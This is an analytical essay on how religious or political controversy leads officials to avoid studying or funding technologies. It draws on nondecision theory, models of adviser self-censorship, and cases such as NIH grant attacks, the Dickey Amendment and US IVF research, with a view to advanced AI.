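# How Religious or Political Controversy Makes a Technology Off-Limits to Officials, and What This Means for Advanced AI

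## What it means for a topic to be off-limits to officials

Religious or political controversy is one reason governments leave many new technologies unexamined. A technology can become so controversial that officials can expect trouble for studying it, funding research on it or raising it in a meeting. American administrations avoided research on in vitro fertilization for years, while Britain debated the issue and passed a law. The Pentagon dropped a planned prediction market in 2003 as soon as senators attacked it. Something similar could happen with advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best of the day, including hypothetical ones that surpass people at most intellectual work.

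In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether national or international authorities would see an intelligence explosion coming, a runaway process in which AI systems more capable than people quickly build still more capable ones. Carrigan quotes the passage at length in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Bostrom remarked that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard, and he attributed this to a widely shared perception that nothing of the kind was imminent. He expected that once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be near, the agencies would start to monitor researchers, a state could nationalize any project that made enough progress, and political elites who took the danger seriously might regulate or outlaw civilian work.

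Carrigan calls this politically naive, not least because Bostrom assumed that technology firms stood outside the national security establishment. Officials may also think a development possible, even likely, and still avoid it because of the consequences of getting involved. Controversy is probably not needed to explain the inattention of 2014, since superintelligence did not seem imminent. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites surveys in which most machine-learning researchers expected human-level machine intelligence by 2050 or 2060, with superintelligence likely to follow within another thirty years. But controversy is a second possible cause of official inattention, and it could keep officials away even after they come to believe the development is possible.

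### Definition and look-alikes

A topic is off-limits when officials avoid studying, funding or discussing it because being associated with it harms them politically or professionally, whatever the topic's merits. "Officials" here means legislators, ministers, agency staff and members of public advisory bodies. In an ordinary political dispute, officials are harmed by taking the wrong side, but an off-limits topic harms those who take it up at all, even if they want to study it in order to argue against it.

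A ban passed after debate can look much like official silence, since the government funds nothing in either case. *Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2022), an economic study of science, religion and politics, recalls that President George W. Bush severely restricted federal money for embryonic stem-cell research and later vetoed a bill on the subject. He openly gave the sacredness of all human life as his reason. Opponents could attack that reason, and President Obama lifted the restrictions eight years later. A refusal of this kind is a considered moral position because the question was asked and answered, which doesn't happen when officials stay silent.

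Low priority is duller. The official has forty other things to do and would lose nothing by mentioning this one.

Officials may also dismiss a topic as science fiction, which is roughly what Bostrom described. Several governmental bodies had already published reports and national strategies on AI when Bostrom and colleagues wrote their paper, yet they still had to introduce superintelligence as a "controversial and speculative prospect". Officials were plainly willing to talk about AI but left out the part that sounded far-fetched. Disbelief can blur into avoidance, because an official who privately stops thinking the idea absurd may still keep quiet for fear of ridicule.

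### Forms

Avoidance takes several shapes.

- An advisory body lapses because nobody renews it, as happened to the American ethics board that reviewed research on test-tube fertilization.
- Legislators pass a funding rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use its money for a named purpose.
- Officials avoid a word, and either drop the work or carry it on under another name.
- A department cancels a program after a public attack, before anyone has evaluated it.
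- Officials keep silent unprompted, though nobody has forbidden or threatened anything.

A legislature that passes a rider or similar law has decided something, even if the law makes a topic off-limits to officials. Bénabou and colleagues mention a 2012 North Carolina law that barred state agencies from basing coastal policy on scientific predictions of rising seas. The law was an open choice for the legislators, but it made a body of evidence untouchable for agency staff. If the staff had also stopped measuring tides, which the law as described did not forbid, that would have been a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid more than a rule or threat actually rules out. For each case, it therefore helps to ask for whom the topic is off-limits and whether the people who made it so ever argued about the substance.

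### Nondecisions

Unprompted silence is the hardest of these forms to study because nothing happens. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave scholars a vocabulary for it. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), they complained that their colleagues looked for power only where somebody made a decision, and so missed the power to keep a question from coming up. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they defined a nondecision as the outcome when an issue never reaches the point where officials must decide it. They argued that this happens when a community's dominant values, its accepted rules of the game, the power relations among its groups and its instruments of force, alone or together, stop a grievance from growing into an issue. They called this lasting bias against some issues the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they borrowed from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider.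 They also sharply distinguished nondecisions from decisions not to act, in which the question has at least come up for a decision.

Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a small town that two sociologists had studied under the name of Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints but kept them to themselves. They knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it traditionally decided everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody had rejected the complaints, and the leaders who could have done so may not have known about them. Bachrach and Baratz concede that the administrators made a decision, but they decided to say nothing because they could foresee how their complaints would be received.

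A related idea is the "rule of anticipated reactions", which Bachrach and Baratz take from Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only the bills that most members will like, all of them will pass, but an observer can't judge the president's power from that record. An agency that proposes only research its funders will tolerate will have a similarly perfect record. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz add the reverse case, in which a person grudgingly conforms to what he thinks someone else wants, then learns that he misread the other person's wishes or that no punishment was ever coming. A topic can therefore stay off-limits because officials fear a punishment that nobody would have imposed.

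The article also offers a way to distinguish moral refusal from silence. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a Southern town whose white citizens obey a court's desegregation order for different reasons. Local officials comply because they fear a contempt charge, which the article calls power. Some moderates comply because they find the order reasonable, which it calls authority. Others follow townspeople they respect, which it calls influence. Similarly, an agency head who will not fund embryo research might fear a hostile committee, follow respected colleagues, or think the research wrong. In the last case, nobody has silenced the official. Fear fits the definition of an off-limits topic, while deference fits it only to the extent that the official worries about standing among peers.

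*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), an early critique of the concept, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated nondecisions that somebody brings about by covert control with those that arise from a general mobilization of bias. It also judged their framework a poor aid to empirical work. The first objection is fair, and it matters here because a remedy for one kind would not fix the other. A committee chairman who quietly warns an agency off a subject has done something a historian might document, but no one person is responsible when an agency avoids a subject because of the political mood in the capital. Applying the concept to officials also stretches it somewhat. Bachrach and Baratz had in mind the grievances of people whom a community's rules disadvantaged, such as Black Southerners, whereas an official who avoids a technology may have no grievance and a good deal of power.

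### Evidence that controversy is the cause

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that their method required mind-reading. They replied that courts infer intent from behavior, and that a political scientist can do the same by watching a situation closely. A nondecision is invisible, but an observer can see the latent issue and the bias against it.

The timing of officials' silence can help explain it. If they stop discussing a technology just after a public attack and resume when the attackers lose office or interest, while the science hasn't changed, controversy is the likely cause. If they were silent because the technology was a low priority, their silence should change with budgets and workloads. If they didn't believe the technology would work, it should change with technical results.

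Refusing free help is another sign that a topic is off-limits. An office that is merely busy will usually accept a finished report from outside, or let another body pay for a study. An office that turns down even these is avoiding the topic. A program that continues under a blander title is also fairly strong evidence that the old title had become dangerous, because people seldom invent a new name for a subject they consider trivial or imaginary.

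Officials' own testimony comes closest to proving that a topic was off-limits. They may explain in memoranda why they avoided it, or describe in interviews conversations they would not have had in public. But a former official who overlooked something important has a strong motive to say, years later, that politics made it impossible to address.

A record of argument helps distinguish a considered refusal from avoidance of an off-limits topic. If officials held a hearing or a vote and gave a reason that addresses the matter itself, it is fair to presume they meant what they said. Even then, a debate among legislators does not explain why an agency stayed silent beforehand or why it went further than the law required.

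None of these signs is enough on its own. By most of them, though, the intelligence agencies in Bostrom's passage seem to have been disbelievers, since nothing in it suggests that they feared the subject. The remaining method is to compare two countries with similar science and money, only one of which has the dispute, and see which government acts. But countries differ in many ways at once, so it helps to have some explanation of why a technology causes uproar in one place and not in another.

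### Why countries differ: party systems

*The Two Worlds of Morality Politics*, by Green-Pedersen, Engeli and Larsen, is a well-known account of morality policy in Western Europe, meaning policy on questions that people treat as matters of right and wrong rather than of costs and benefits. It compares Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark and the United Kingdom, and argues that conflict over such questions takes one of two forms. In what it calls the religious world, religious and secular actors are already in conflict, above all in the party system, and parties take up an issue such as abortion because it fits that conflict. In the secular world there is no such general conflict, so parties seldom fight over the issue, and the terms of debate vary from one issue to the next.

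Britain has a state church but counts as part of the secular world, because the classification depends on whether religion divides the parties. Thomson's *Book Review* (2013) of *Morality Politics in Western Europe* (2012), which the three researchers edited, illustrates the contrast with Spain. Spanish parties have repeatedly put abortion in their manifestos since the late 1970s. Of the book's five issues (abortion, assisted reproduction, embryo research, euthanasia and same-sex partnership), Britain's Liberal Democrats have mentioned only one, once, since 1964. Embryo research caused comparatively little trouble in Britain, which Thomson attributes largely to the Blair government's habit of linking it to the growth of British science and technology.

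Spain fits the pattern less neatly than it first appears to, because it has no Christian Democratic party like Germany's. The dispute there is between left and right. The conservative Partido Popular has argued about abortion in openly religious terms, but about same-sex marriage in "unsecular" terms, which means taking a traditional Christian position in non-religious language. Searching for religious words will therefore miss some religious controversy.

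Party conflict can push officials to decide a question, even though it also makes the topic politically risky for them to raise. In Spain, left-wing parties used secular arguments to force moral issues onto the agenda. Without such conflict, a question can go undecided because no party gains by raising it. Britain and Denmark, where no major party is religious, have ended up with less permissive rules on the five issues taken together than the Netherlands and Spain. A topic's absence from party manifestos doesn't show that it is off-limits either. British parties said almost nothing about embryo research in their manifestos while British governments were promoting it.

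The United States is a harder case. In the book that Engeli and her colleagues edited, the political scientist Donley Studlar argues that a "God gap" led the country to join the religious world, although it has no religious party in the European sense. Thomson doubts that the European conclusions carry over so easily, because American federalism and the strength of religion in both parties make the debate vary greatly from place to place. Hurka (2018) has a reservation about the theory in general and would add a second dimension, the institutional venue of the conflict, because it matters whether parties fight over an issue as parties or leave it to parliament.

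The theory is also limited in scope. The 2012 book defines morality issues as questions of death, reproduction and marriage, and leaves out warfare and animal rights. The theory was not designed for prediction markets or software. The mechanism might still apply more widely, since any technology could in principle become part of an existing conflict between parties, but only the cases can show whether it does.

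### Why countries differ: states that block discoveries

Bénabou and colleagues ask when rulers would find it worthwhile to suppress knowledge that threatens belief. In their model, discoveries arrive by chance and raise productivity by a factor of $1+\gamma$. Some also contradict religious doctrine and, if they spread, reduce the population's stock of religious belief from $b$ to $(1-\delta)b$. A government that represents a religious majority must decide in advance whether to pay for a censorship or propaganda apparatus. A Church can repair the damage by reinterpreting doctrine, at some cost to itself.

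For a very religious society the government blocks threatening discoveries when

$$R^{-1}(\phi(a)) \le \lambda p_R\,[V(b)-(1+\gamma)V((1-\delta)b)].$$

The left side is the tax rate that pays for the censorship apparatus. It rises with the level of knowledge, $a$, because a more sophisticated society is harder to censor. On the right, $\lambda$ is the chance of a discovery and $p_R$ is the share of discoveries that erode belief. The bracket is what religious citizens stand to lose, which is their welfare with faith intact, $V(b)$, minus their welfare in a richer society with weaker faith.

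The government never blocks science when religious belief is weak or of middling strength. If belief is weak, even religious citizens prefer ordinary public services to religious ones, so there is nothing worth protecting. If it is middling, the Church will repair its doctrine itself, so the state doesn't need to step in. Three long-run patterns result. In the "Western European" pattern, science is unrestricted and religiosity declines. In the "theocratic" pattern, the state protects dogma and knowledge stagnates. In the "American" pattern, science mostly proceeds, doctrine adapts, and religion keeps some legal and fiscal advantages. The American pattern is not especially secure, because rising income inequality can bring rich and poor believers together in a coalition that starts to block science.

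The model shows that a religious country need not suppress anything, and that the adaptability of its churches can matter as much as their strength. It has two drawbacks as an account of official silence. First, the government in the model deliberately sets up an apparatus for suppression, whereas a nondecision requires no apparatus and perhaps no intention. Second, discoveries in the model do harm by contradicting what a faith teaches about the world, but embryo research doesn't refute any doctrine, and those who object to it say that it is morally wrong.

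The same authors find that residents of more religious countries tend to file fewer patent applications per head. They measure religiosity as the share of people who describe themselves as religious in surveys from 1980 to 2010. With no other variables in the regression, a religious share ten percentage points higher is associated with about 37 percent fewer applications per head (a coefficient of −4.67, with the logarithm of patents per head as the outcome). The gap falls to about 17 percent (a coefficient of −1.87) but remains statistically significant when they control for income, population, patent protection, higher education, foreign investment, religious freedom, the survey year and the country's main religion. The relationship is also negative across American states.

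Bénabou and colleagues do not claim that any of these relationships are causal, and in their own model causation runs both ways. The pattern does not appear in countries that are or were Communist. They describe the findings as entirely robust to the choice of religiosity measure, which is a slight overstatement, because the estimate for church attendance across countries is no longer statistically significant once they account for the dominant religion. Patents are also an indirect measure of what officials do. A religious country might file few patents because its government shuts down research or because fewer of its people go into research, and the regression cannot separate these two explanations.

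## Why officials stay silent: models and evidence

Party systems and churches may explain why a technology is disputed in one country and not another, but they don't explain why an official with no strong feelings about it would keep quiet. Psychologists have tested how people judge someone who considers a forbidden question, and economists have modeled what an adviser does when she expects to be judged that way. There is less field evidence, and much of it concerns scientists rather than officials.

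### How observers judge deliberation

A sacred value is one that a community refuses to trade against money or convenience. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied what happens when someone appears to consider such a trade in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a trade-off taboo if it sets a sacred value against a secular one, as when a hospital weighs a child's life against its budget. It is tragic if both values are sacred, as when the hospital can save only one of two children. Sacred values need not be religious, and the researchers' examples include racial equality and, for radical libertarians, individual autonomy. They expected the comparison itself to offend observers, who would think worse of a person the longer he considered a taboo trade-off, even if he upheld the sacred value in the end.

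The first experiment drew on 127 undergraduates recruited from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994, and selected those whose opinions fitted one of four camps: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five ordinary transactions, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The libertarians were hardly annoyed by either kind, so a proposal that is ruinous before one audience can be harmless before another.

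The questionnaire also described an elected member of the student government who refused to oppose funding for a campus group. The group had invited a speaker who wanted to let people buy adoption rights. Students who felt more outrage at taboo deals tended to think worse of this politician, although the correlations were modest (about 0.3). He had only declined to punish someone else, without endorsing anything himself. A minister who lets an agency pay for a contested study is in a similar position.

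The second experiment directly tested the effect of deliberation. Each of 228 people read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages a large hospital. In the taboo versions, a five-year-old named Johnny needs a liver transplant that will cost $1 million, which Robert could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, Robert must choose which of two sick boys gets the only liver. He either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very hard and makes it only after long thought.

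When Robert faced the taboo choice and quickly saved Johnny, outrage averaged 1.51, the lowest of all eight versions. When he saved Johnny after long thought, it averaged about 3.4. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. In the tragic versions, longer thought instead reduced outrage, which averaged 3.18 when he agonized and 4.37 when he decided quickly, whichever boy he saved.

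If officials face audiences like these, their safest response to a proposal that offends a sacred value is an immediate no. A hearing, a commission or a pilot grant means deliberating at length in public, which may hurt them even if they end up giving the answer the audience wanted. *The boundaries of the thinkable* (Tetlock and Oppenheimer, 2008) makes the related point that someone who asks what is so special about a political community's sacred value comes across as a dim-witted or ill-intentioned outsider. Stem-cell research is one of its examples.

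The experiment supports this only up to a point. A score of 3.4 is still below the middle of the scale, and Robert's final choice affected outrage more than the time he took. The story also combined time with difficulty, so readers may have disliked that Robert found the choice hard, rather than how long he deliberated. They also knew exactly how long he had thought, which voters seldom know about an official unless the work is public. The result may therefore be less relevant to whether officials think about a forbidden question than to whether they do so publicly.

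Not all the taboos concern money. In the same series of experiments, Tetlock and colleagues found that racial egalitarians were the angriest at people who used statistics about race to judge individuals. Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject what-if questions about Bible stories, and just considering such questions led them to reaffirm their faith. These cases are closer to the position of an official who wants to find something out and is not considering a trade-off.

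### Redescribing the choice

This kind of outrage often subsides. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reviews research in which people went along with a taboo trade-off once somebody had redescribed it as routine or tragic. *Sacred vs. Pseudo-Sacred Values* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic) explains how this can work. An official can make the trade-off look routine by telling voters that no car or airplane is perfectly safe and that everyone already accepts some risk for a reasonable price. Or the official can make it look tragic by pointing out that the money for one patient would save several others elsewhere. The choice is then between lives, so long deliberation looks wise.

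Critics accused President Clinton of selling access to the Lincoln Bedroom, reportedly for around $250,000. Clinton answered that friends do favors for friends, and an experiment based on the episode found that this description reduced people's outrage considerably, especially among Democrats. The Blair government often linked embryo research to the growth of British science, which may have worked in the same way by making the research look like ordinary industrial policy.

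Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic suggest that political competition is part of the reason topics stay off-limits even when a few well-chosen words could make them acceptable to discuss. A candidate can hint that a rival who wants to cut the military budget is putting a price on national honor, and can attack the rival's attempts to describe the cut in any other way. An official who expects no opponent to gain from the taboo can try such a redescription with less risk, which may be one reason the same technology is easier to discuss where parties have not made it an issue.

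They also warn that nearly all the research on taboo trade-offs measures the values people profess, mostly when little is at stake, and they expect deference to sacred values to decline as the stakes rise. They imagine a rival power editing the genomes of fertilized eggs to make its next generation smarter, stronger and more beautiful. Americans would be slow to acknowledge the threat, they predict, "but not fatally so", and would eventually find a way to protect themselves while distancing themselves from the eugenics of the last century. This is a guess, and it assumes the threat develops slowly enough for people to adjust.

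### An unbiased adviser's reason to mislead

Officials may hide their views even from superiors who would not be outraged by them. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that an adviser may mislead a decision-maker who shares her goals. He imagines a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She isn't racist, but a racist would give the same advice. If she says what she thinks, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other matters. So she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgment. But the policymaker knows that she has this motive, so even a sincere recommendation would not convince him.

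The model is a game between an adviser and a decision-maker. With probability $r$, which is her reputation, the adviser is unbiased, meaning she shares the decision-maker's preferences. Otherwise she is biased and always wants the highest possible action. Only she knows which type she is. The game goes as follows.

1. The world is in state 0 or state 1, with equal probability. For present purposes, let state 1 mean that a technology deserves the government's attention.
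2. The adviser receives a signal about the state, which is right with probability $g$, somewhere between one half and one. The decision-maker receives no signal.
3. The adviser reports 0 or 1. She can lie, and a report costs her nothing in itself.
4. The decision-maker chooses how much to do. His best choice equals the probability that he now gives to state 1.
5. Both learn the true state. The decision-maker revises his opinion of the adviser, and they play once more with a new and unrelated question.

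Morris solves the game from the end. In the last round nobody has a reputation to protect, so an unbiased adviser tells the truth and a biased one reports 1 regardless. On hearing 1, the decision-maker chooses

$$\frac{1-r+rg}{2-r},$$

which rises with the adviser's reputation. If signals are right three times in four, an adviser with a reputation of 0.9 can move him from 0.50 to about 0.70, whereas one with a reputation of 0.5 gets him only to 0.58. Both types therefore want to enter the last round with a good name. The unbiased adviser needs no vanity for this, because a good name is what makes her honest advice effective.

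In the first round, a biased adviser must report 1 more often than an unbiased one. If she didn't, reporting 1 wouldn't hurt her reputation, and she would do it every time. So whenever reports carry any information, reporting 1 lowers an adviser's reputation even if she is right, and reporting 0 raises it. Suppose again that signals are right three times in four, that nine advisers in ten are unbiased and truthful, and that the biased ones always report 1. By Morris's formulas, reporting 1 lowers an adviser's reputation from 90 percent to 87 percent if she is right and to 69 percent if she is wrong. Reporting 0 raises it to 100 percent either way.

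An unbiased adviser whose signal is 1 thus wants to report it to improve the current decision, but she also has a reason to report 0, so that the decision-maker will listen to her later. If the later decisions matter enough to her, she will sometimes lie. These lies make honesty harder for everyone. A report of 1 is now more likely to come from a biased adviser, so it does more damage to an adviser's reputation. The decision-maker also learns less from a report of 0, because he knows that unbiased advisers give it whatever they have seen. A false 0 therefore distorts his decision less and is easier to justify. Because a report of 1 persuades nobody and badly damages their reputations, biased advisers begin to report 0 as well.

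Morris proves that if the later decisions are important enough relative to the present one, this process leaves only one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior in which nobody can do better by changing only their own part. In that equilibrium, the adviser's reports are unrelated to the signals, so the decision-maker learns nothing about the question or the adviser. Bénabou and colleagues model a government that suppresses knowledge because the citizens it represents prefer to do without it, but in Morris's model the truth can be lost even when the decision-maker and the adviser both want it.

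Morris adds that a complete loss of information is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so the damage falls where it matters least. This is less reassuring for a new technology, because the two questions in Morris's game are unrelated, while a minor decision about a technology can have later consequences. Commissioning a first study is a minor decision at the time, and an official may sensibly save her credibility for the budget, but the study may be badly missed ten years later.

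The result also depends on the audience knowing the direction of the bias. If some advisers are biased toward 1 and equally many toward 0, an unbiased adviser can tell the truth, at least when only two reports are possible. A technology with fanatics on both sides might therefore be easier to discuss honestly than one with fanatics on only one side. The decision-maker still has reason to care about bias, because his suspicion sometimes restrains a biased adviser and helps him find out who is biased. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the honest advice he loses.

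### Evidence that an adviser can show but not fake

In Morris's model the adviser offers an opinion that nobody can check. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2024) models an adviser who may or may not find evidence, can't fabricate it, and can pretend to have found nothing. The paper finds that whether evidence is safer to present than an opinion depends on who is likely to have it. If biased advisers are more likely to have it, perhaps because they looked harder, then presenting it suggests bias. Advisers who care enough about their reputations may then hide it, even when everyone involved would prefer the decision it supports. If unbiased advisers are more likely to have it, silence suggests bias, and advisers who care strongly about their reputations disclose all the evidence they find.

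So when a government leaves a controversial technology to enthusiasts, the evidence about it may become suspect too. Orzach proposes that advisers commit to publishing their results before they know them, as some medical and economic researchers do when they register a study in advance. An adviser who refuses then looks biased, so advisers who care about their reputations have a reason to disclose. A law requiring an agency to report on a subject every year might have a similar effect, because staff would reveal nothing about themselves by writing the report.

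### Loury's account of self-censorship

Morris credits the basic argument to the economist Glenn Loury, who set it out in 1994 without a formal model. Loury observed that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing, and that the community withdraws good standing from those who speak offensively. A listener who knows nothing else about an offensive speaker therefore has reason to think him less likely to share the community's values. Orzach recalls one of Loury's examples, the economic boycotts of South Africa. People committed to justice stayed out of technical arguments about what the boycotts achieved, so anyone who raised such an argument looked uncommitted.

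The listener's inference in this account is reasonable and correct as far as it goes, and it becomes more accurate as more of the faithful fall silent. In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, a lecture at Stanford, Loury (2026) describes self-censorship as an equilibrium rather than a failure of character. Speakers weigh the chance of persuading anyone against the harm of looking like the wrong kind of person. Cautious people in the middle stop speaking first, leaving those who are safe from punishment and those who don't care what the audience thinks. Others mistake the resulting silence for agreement and become more cautious still.

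Loury's examples are race, university life and the war in Gaza, but his remarks on multiple audiences also apply to officials. A civil servant who testifies about a technology speaks to the committee, her own department, the press and several lobbies at once, and the risk of speaking candidly depends on the harshest of them. Loury thinks people are more likely to be candid when they are anonymous, when debate is structured, and when an institution signs a report instead of a person. He infers this from his argument and does not test it.

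### An invented example

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one adviser in ten is a zealot about a technology and always raises it. The other nine are neutral, and 20 percent of the time they have good reason to raise it. If all ten speak honestly, a randomly chosen adviser raises the topic with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the probability that an adviser who raises it is a zealot is 0.1/0.28, or about 36 percent. That probability rises as neutral advisers fall silent.

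| Share of neutral advisers with good reason who speak | Chance that a speaker is a zealot |
|---|---|
| All | 36% |
| Half | 53% |
| A quarter | 69% |
| None | 100% |

Suppose an adviser loses $C$ if listeners are certain she is a zealot, and a proportionate part of $C$ if they only suspect it, so that she loses $0.36C$ if they think she is 36 percent likely to be one. Suppose also that speaking is worth $B$ to a neutral adviser who has good reason to speak. If everyone else is candid, she is better off speaking when $B$ is greater than $0.36C$. If every other neutral adviser is silent, she is better off speaking only when $B$ is greater than $C$. When $B$ is between $0.36C$ and $C$, general candor and general silence are both stable. Two countries with the same science, zealots and penalties could therefore settle into opposite habits, perhaps because of a single scandal that everyone has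 since forgotten.

The tipping point is easy to calculate. If a share $s$ of the neutral advisers with good reason speak, the chance that a speaker is a zealot is $0.1/(0.1+0.18s)$, and speaking just pays for itself when

$$s=\tfrac{5}{9}\left(\tfrac{C}{B}-1\right).$$

With $B$ at $0.7C$, this comes to about 24 percent. If somewhat more than that speak up, the others gain by joining them, and if somewhat fewer do, the rest drop out. A public attack that frightens a few people can therefore silence many. A few respected people can end the silence by speaking at the same time, but one person speaking alone changes nothing and looks like a zealot.

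If only one adviser in fifty is a zealot, someone who speaks in a candid group has about a 9 percent chance of being one, so candor is much easier to sustain. But general silence is still stable for any $B$ below $C$, because only zealots break it. Suspicion also depends on how often neutral people have good reason to speak. At the original share of zealots, if that drops from 20 percent of the time to 5, the chance that a speaker in a fully candid group is a zealot rises from 36 percent to 69 percent. Honest advisers are therefore especially easy to mistake for zealots early in the life of a technology, when evidence is scarce.

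In one respect, the example makes candor more attractive than Morris's model does, because $B$ stays the same even if listeners assume that the speaker is a zealot and ignore her. The example also assumes that everyone knows the proportions, which real officials have to guess. If officials all stayed silent, the result would be a nondecision whether or not they had guessed correctly, even though no one had planned it.

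### Scientists on a congressional list

Sociologist Joanna Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008) provides evidence from an actual political attack on research in the United States. It studthe scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. In October several Republicans asked the NIH director to justify ten grants, and the next day a committee staffer mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

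The attacks had therefore caused the researchers on the list worry but no other loss. Kempner interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then sent a survey to all 162 whose grants had come under attack, and 82 (51 percent) replied. Of these, 51 percent said they now removed potentially provocative words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of NIH applications. Another 17 percent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7 percent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for instance by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Kempner's abstract combines these last two groups when it reports that a quarter eliminated whole topics. Four people changed jobs or left the country, and one of them gave up academic research.

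This is a chilling effect in the strict sense, since no rule forbade any of the research. But it did not produce general silence. All but eight of the respondents had already reapplied to the NIH, and 10 percent said they felt proud to be on the list. Most kept doing the same work but described it differently. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk.'"

Morris considers such changes of wording harmless as long as listeners can still work out the meaning, and he leaves them out of his model. Most of Kempner's respondents thought the changes were cosmetic, but some complained that they made the most original research hard to find in the NIH's public database. Respondents also said that NIH project officers often recommended the new wording, and a few said the advice sometimes amounted to proposing a different project. This is the closest the study comes to describing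 how officials behave. The officers helped remove the research from view without stopping it, much as later officials would avoid the word "safety" in AI policy.

Because the survey relied on memory, it cannot show that the controversy caused any of this, as Kempner acknowledges. The respondents described their own motives two or three years after the event, when some had won new grants and others had lost them. A researcher whose project failed for ordinary reasons might prefer to blame Congress. The study also has no comparison group of similar scientists whom nobody attacked. It isn't clear which way the missing half of the sample would have changed the results, since three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena, while eight were eager to talk. Kempner could not check the answers by counting grants on sexual topics, because the researchers had removed the words she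 would have searched for.

Later research has found similar habits elsewhere, but it has the same weakness. Researchers interviewed for *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, a 2025 study of hostility from Swedish counter-environmental movements, reported delaying publication because they expected a backlash. Some of the pressure comes from colleagues rather than politicians. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 review, cites surveys from the United States, Britain and Canada in which 9 to 25 percent of academics and 43 percent of doctoral students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings. In Morris's terms, many of these academics have good reason to worry about their reputations, whoever is in power.

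### The Dickey Amendment

Gun research is a better-known case, and here it was an agency that avoided the subject. In 1996 Congress attached a rider to the spending law that covered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The Dickey Amendment, named after Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, forbade the agency to use its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It did not forbid research on gun injuries, but Congress also took $2.6 million out of the agency's injury budget, the amount the CDC had spent on firearm research the year before, and assigned it to other work.

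The CDC went on counting gun deaths but stopped funding nearly all research into their causes and prevention. In January 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama instructed the agency to resume the research, but Congress gave it no money to do so and the agency did little. In 2018 Congress stated in a report accompanying a spending law that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence. In December 2019 Congress provided $25 million, shared between the CDC and the NIH, and left the rider in force.

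The agency avoided much more than the rider ruled out, but fear may not explain the whole gap. The sum that Congress removed was small for an agency of that size, and the CDC could have found some money elsewhere in its injury budget. But the rider and the cut arrived together, so a comparison of the years before and after 1996 can't separate their effects. Gun deaths had also been falling since 1993, which might have lowered the priority of the subject anyway. A fall in the number of grants doesn't show whether the agency turned researchers away or they stopped applying. Comparing gun research with a subject such as traffic injuries, which the same agency studied without a rider, would help, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of the cut from that of fear. The recovery doesn't separate the two either, because Congress had clarified the rule less than two years before it supplied the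 money.

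## Test-tube fertilization and embryo research in the United States and Britain, 1975–1996

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is an infertility treatment in which doctors remove eggs from a woman's ovaries and fertilize them with sperm in a laboratory dish. They then transfer one or more of the resulting embryos to a womb, where a pregnancy may begin.

Some embryos die during test-tube fertilization, and researchers also study embryos they never intend to transfer to a womb. Anyone who believes that human life begins at fertilization has reason to object to this, whatever the law says about abortion. In the United States, though, the dispute over this work soon merged with the one over abortion. After the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in 1973, right-to-life leaders began to attack fetal research as part of their campaign against abortion, according to Boonstra's *Human Embryo and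 Fetal Research*, a 2001 article for the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights. Congress suspended federal money for such research in 1974. In Massachusetts, scientists who had studied whether antibiotics cross the placenta, partly by examining aborted fetuses, were indicted under an 1814 law against grave robbing. The prosecution failed, but the lawyer Lori Andrews cites it in the Institute of Medicine's *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994) as a sign of how political the field had become.

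IVF was a side issue in all this, since nobody had yet produced a baby that way.

### A rule that depended on a board

The federal health department (then Health, Education, and Welfare, later Health and Human Services) first drafted a policy on IVF in 1973. The draft said, for instance, that the department should not pay for transferring embryos to women until scientists had shown in animals, including primates, that the technique was safe. By August 1975 officials had dropped most of the draft's provisions. The final rule said only that the department could fund no IVF proposal until an ethics board had reviewed it and advised whether it was ethically acceptable. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) explains that officials set a procedure and left the policy for later because a national commission on research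 ethics had advised the department about fetuses but had not discussed IVF.

Requiring board review was a sensible way to handle a question nobody was ready to answer, but without a board, every application failed and no official had to reject it. The department appointed no board until September 1977, so for two years it could not fund any IVF research. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that without federal money, experimentation in the United States had virtually ceased.

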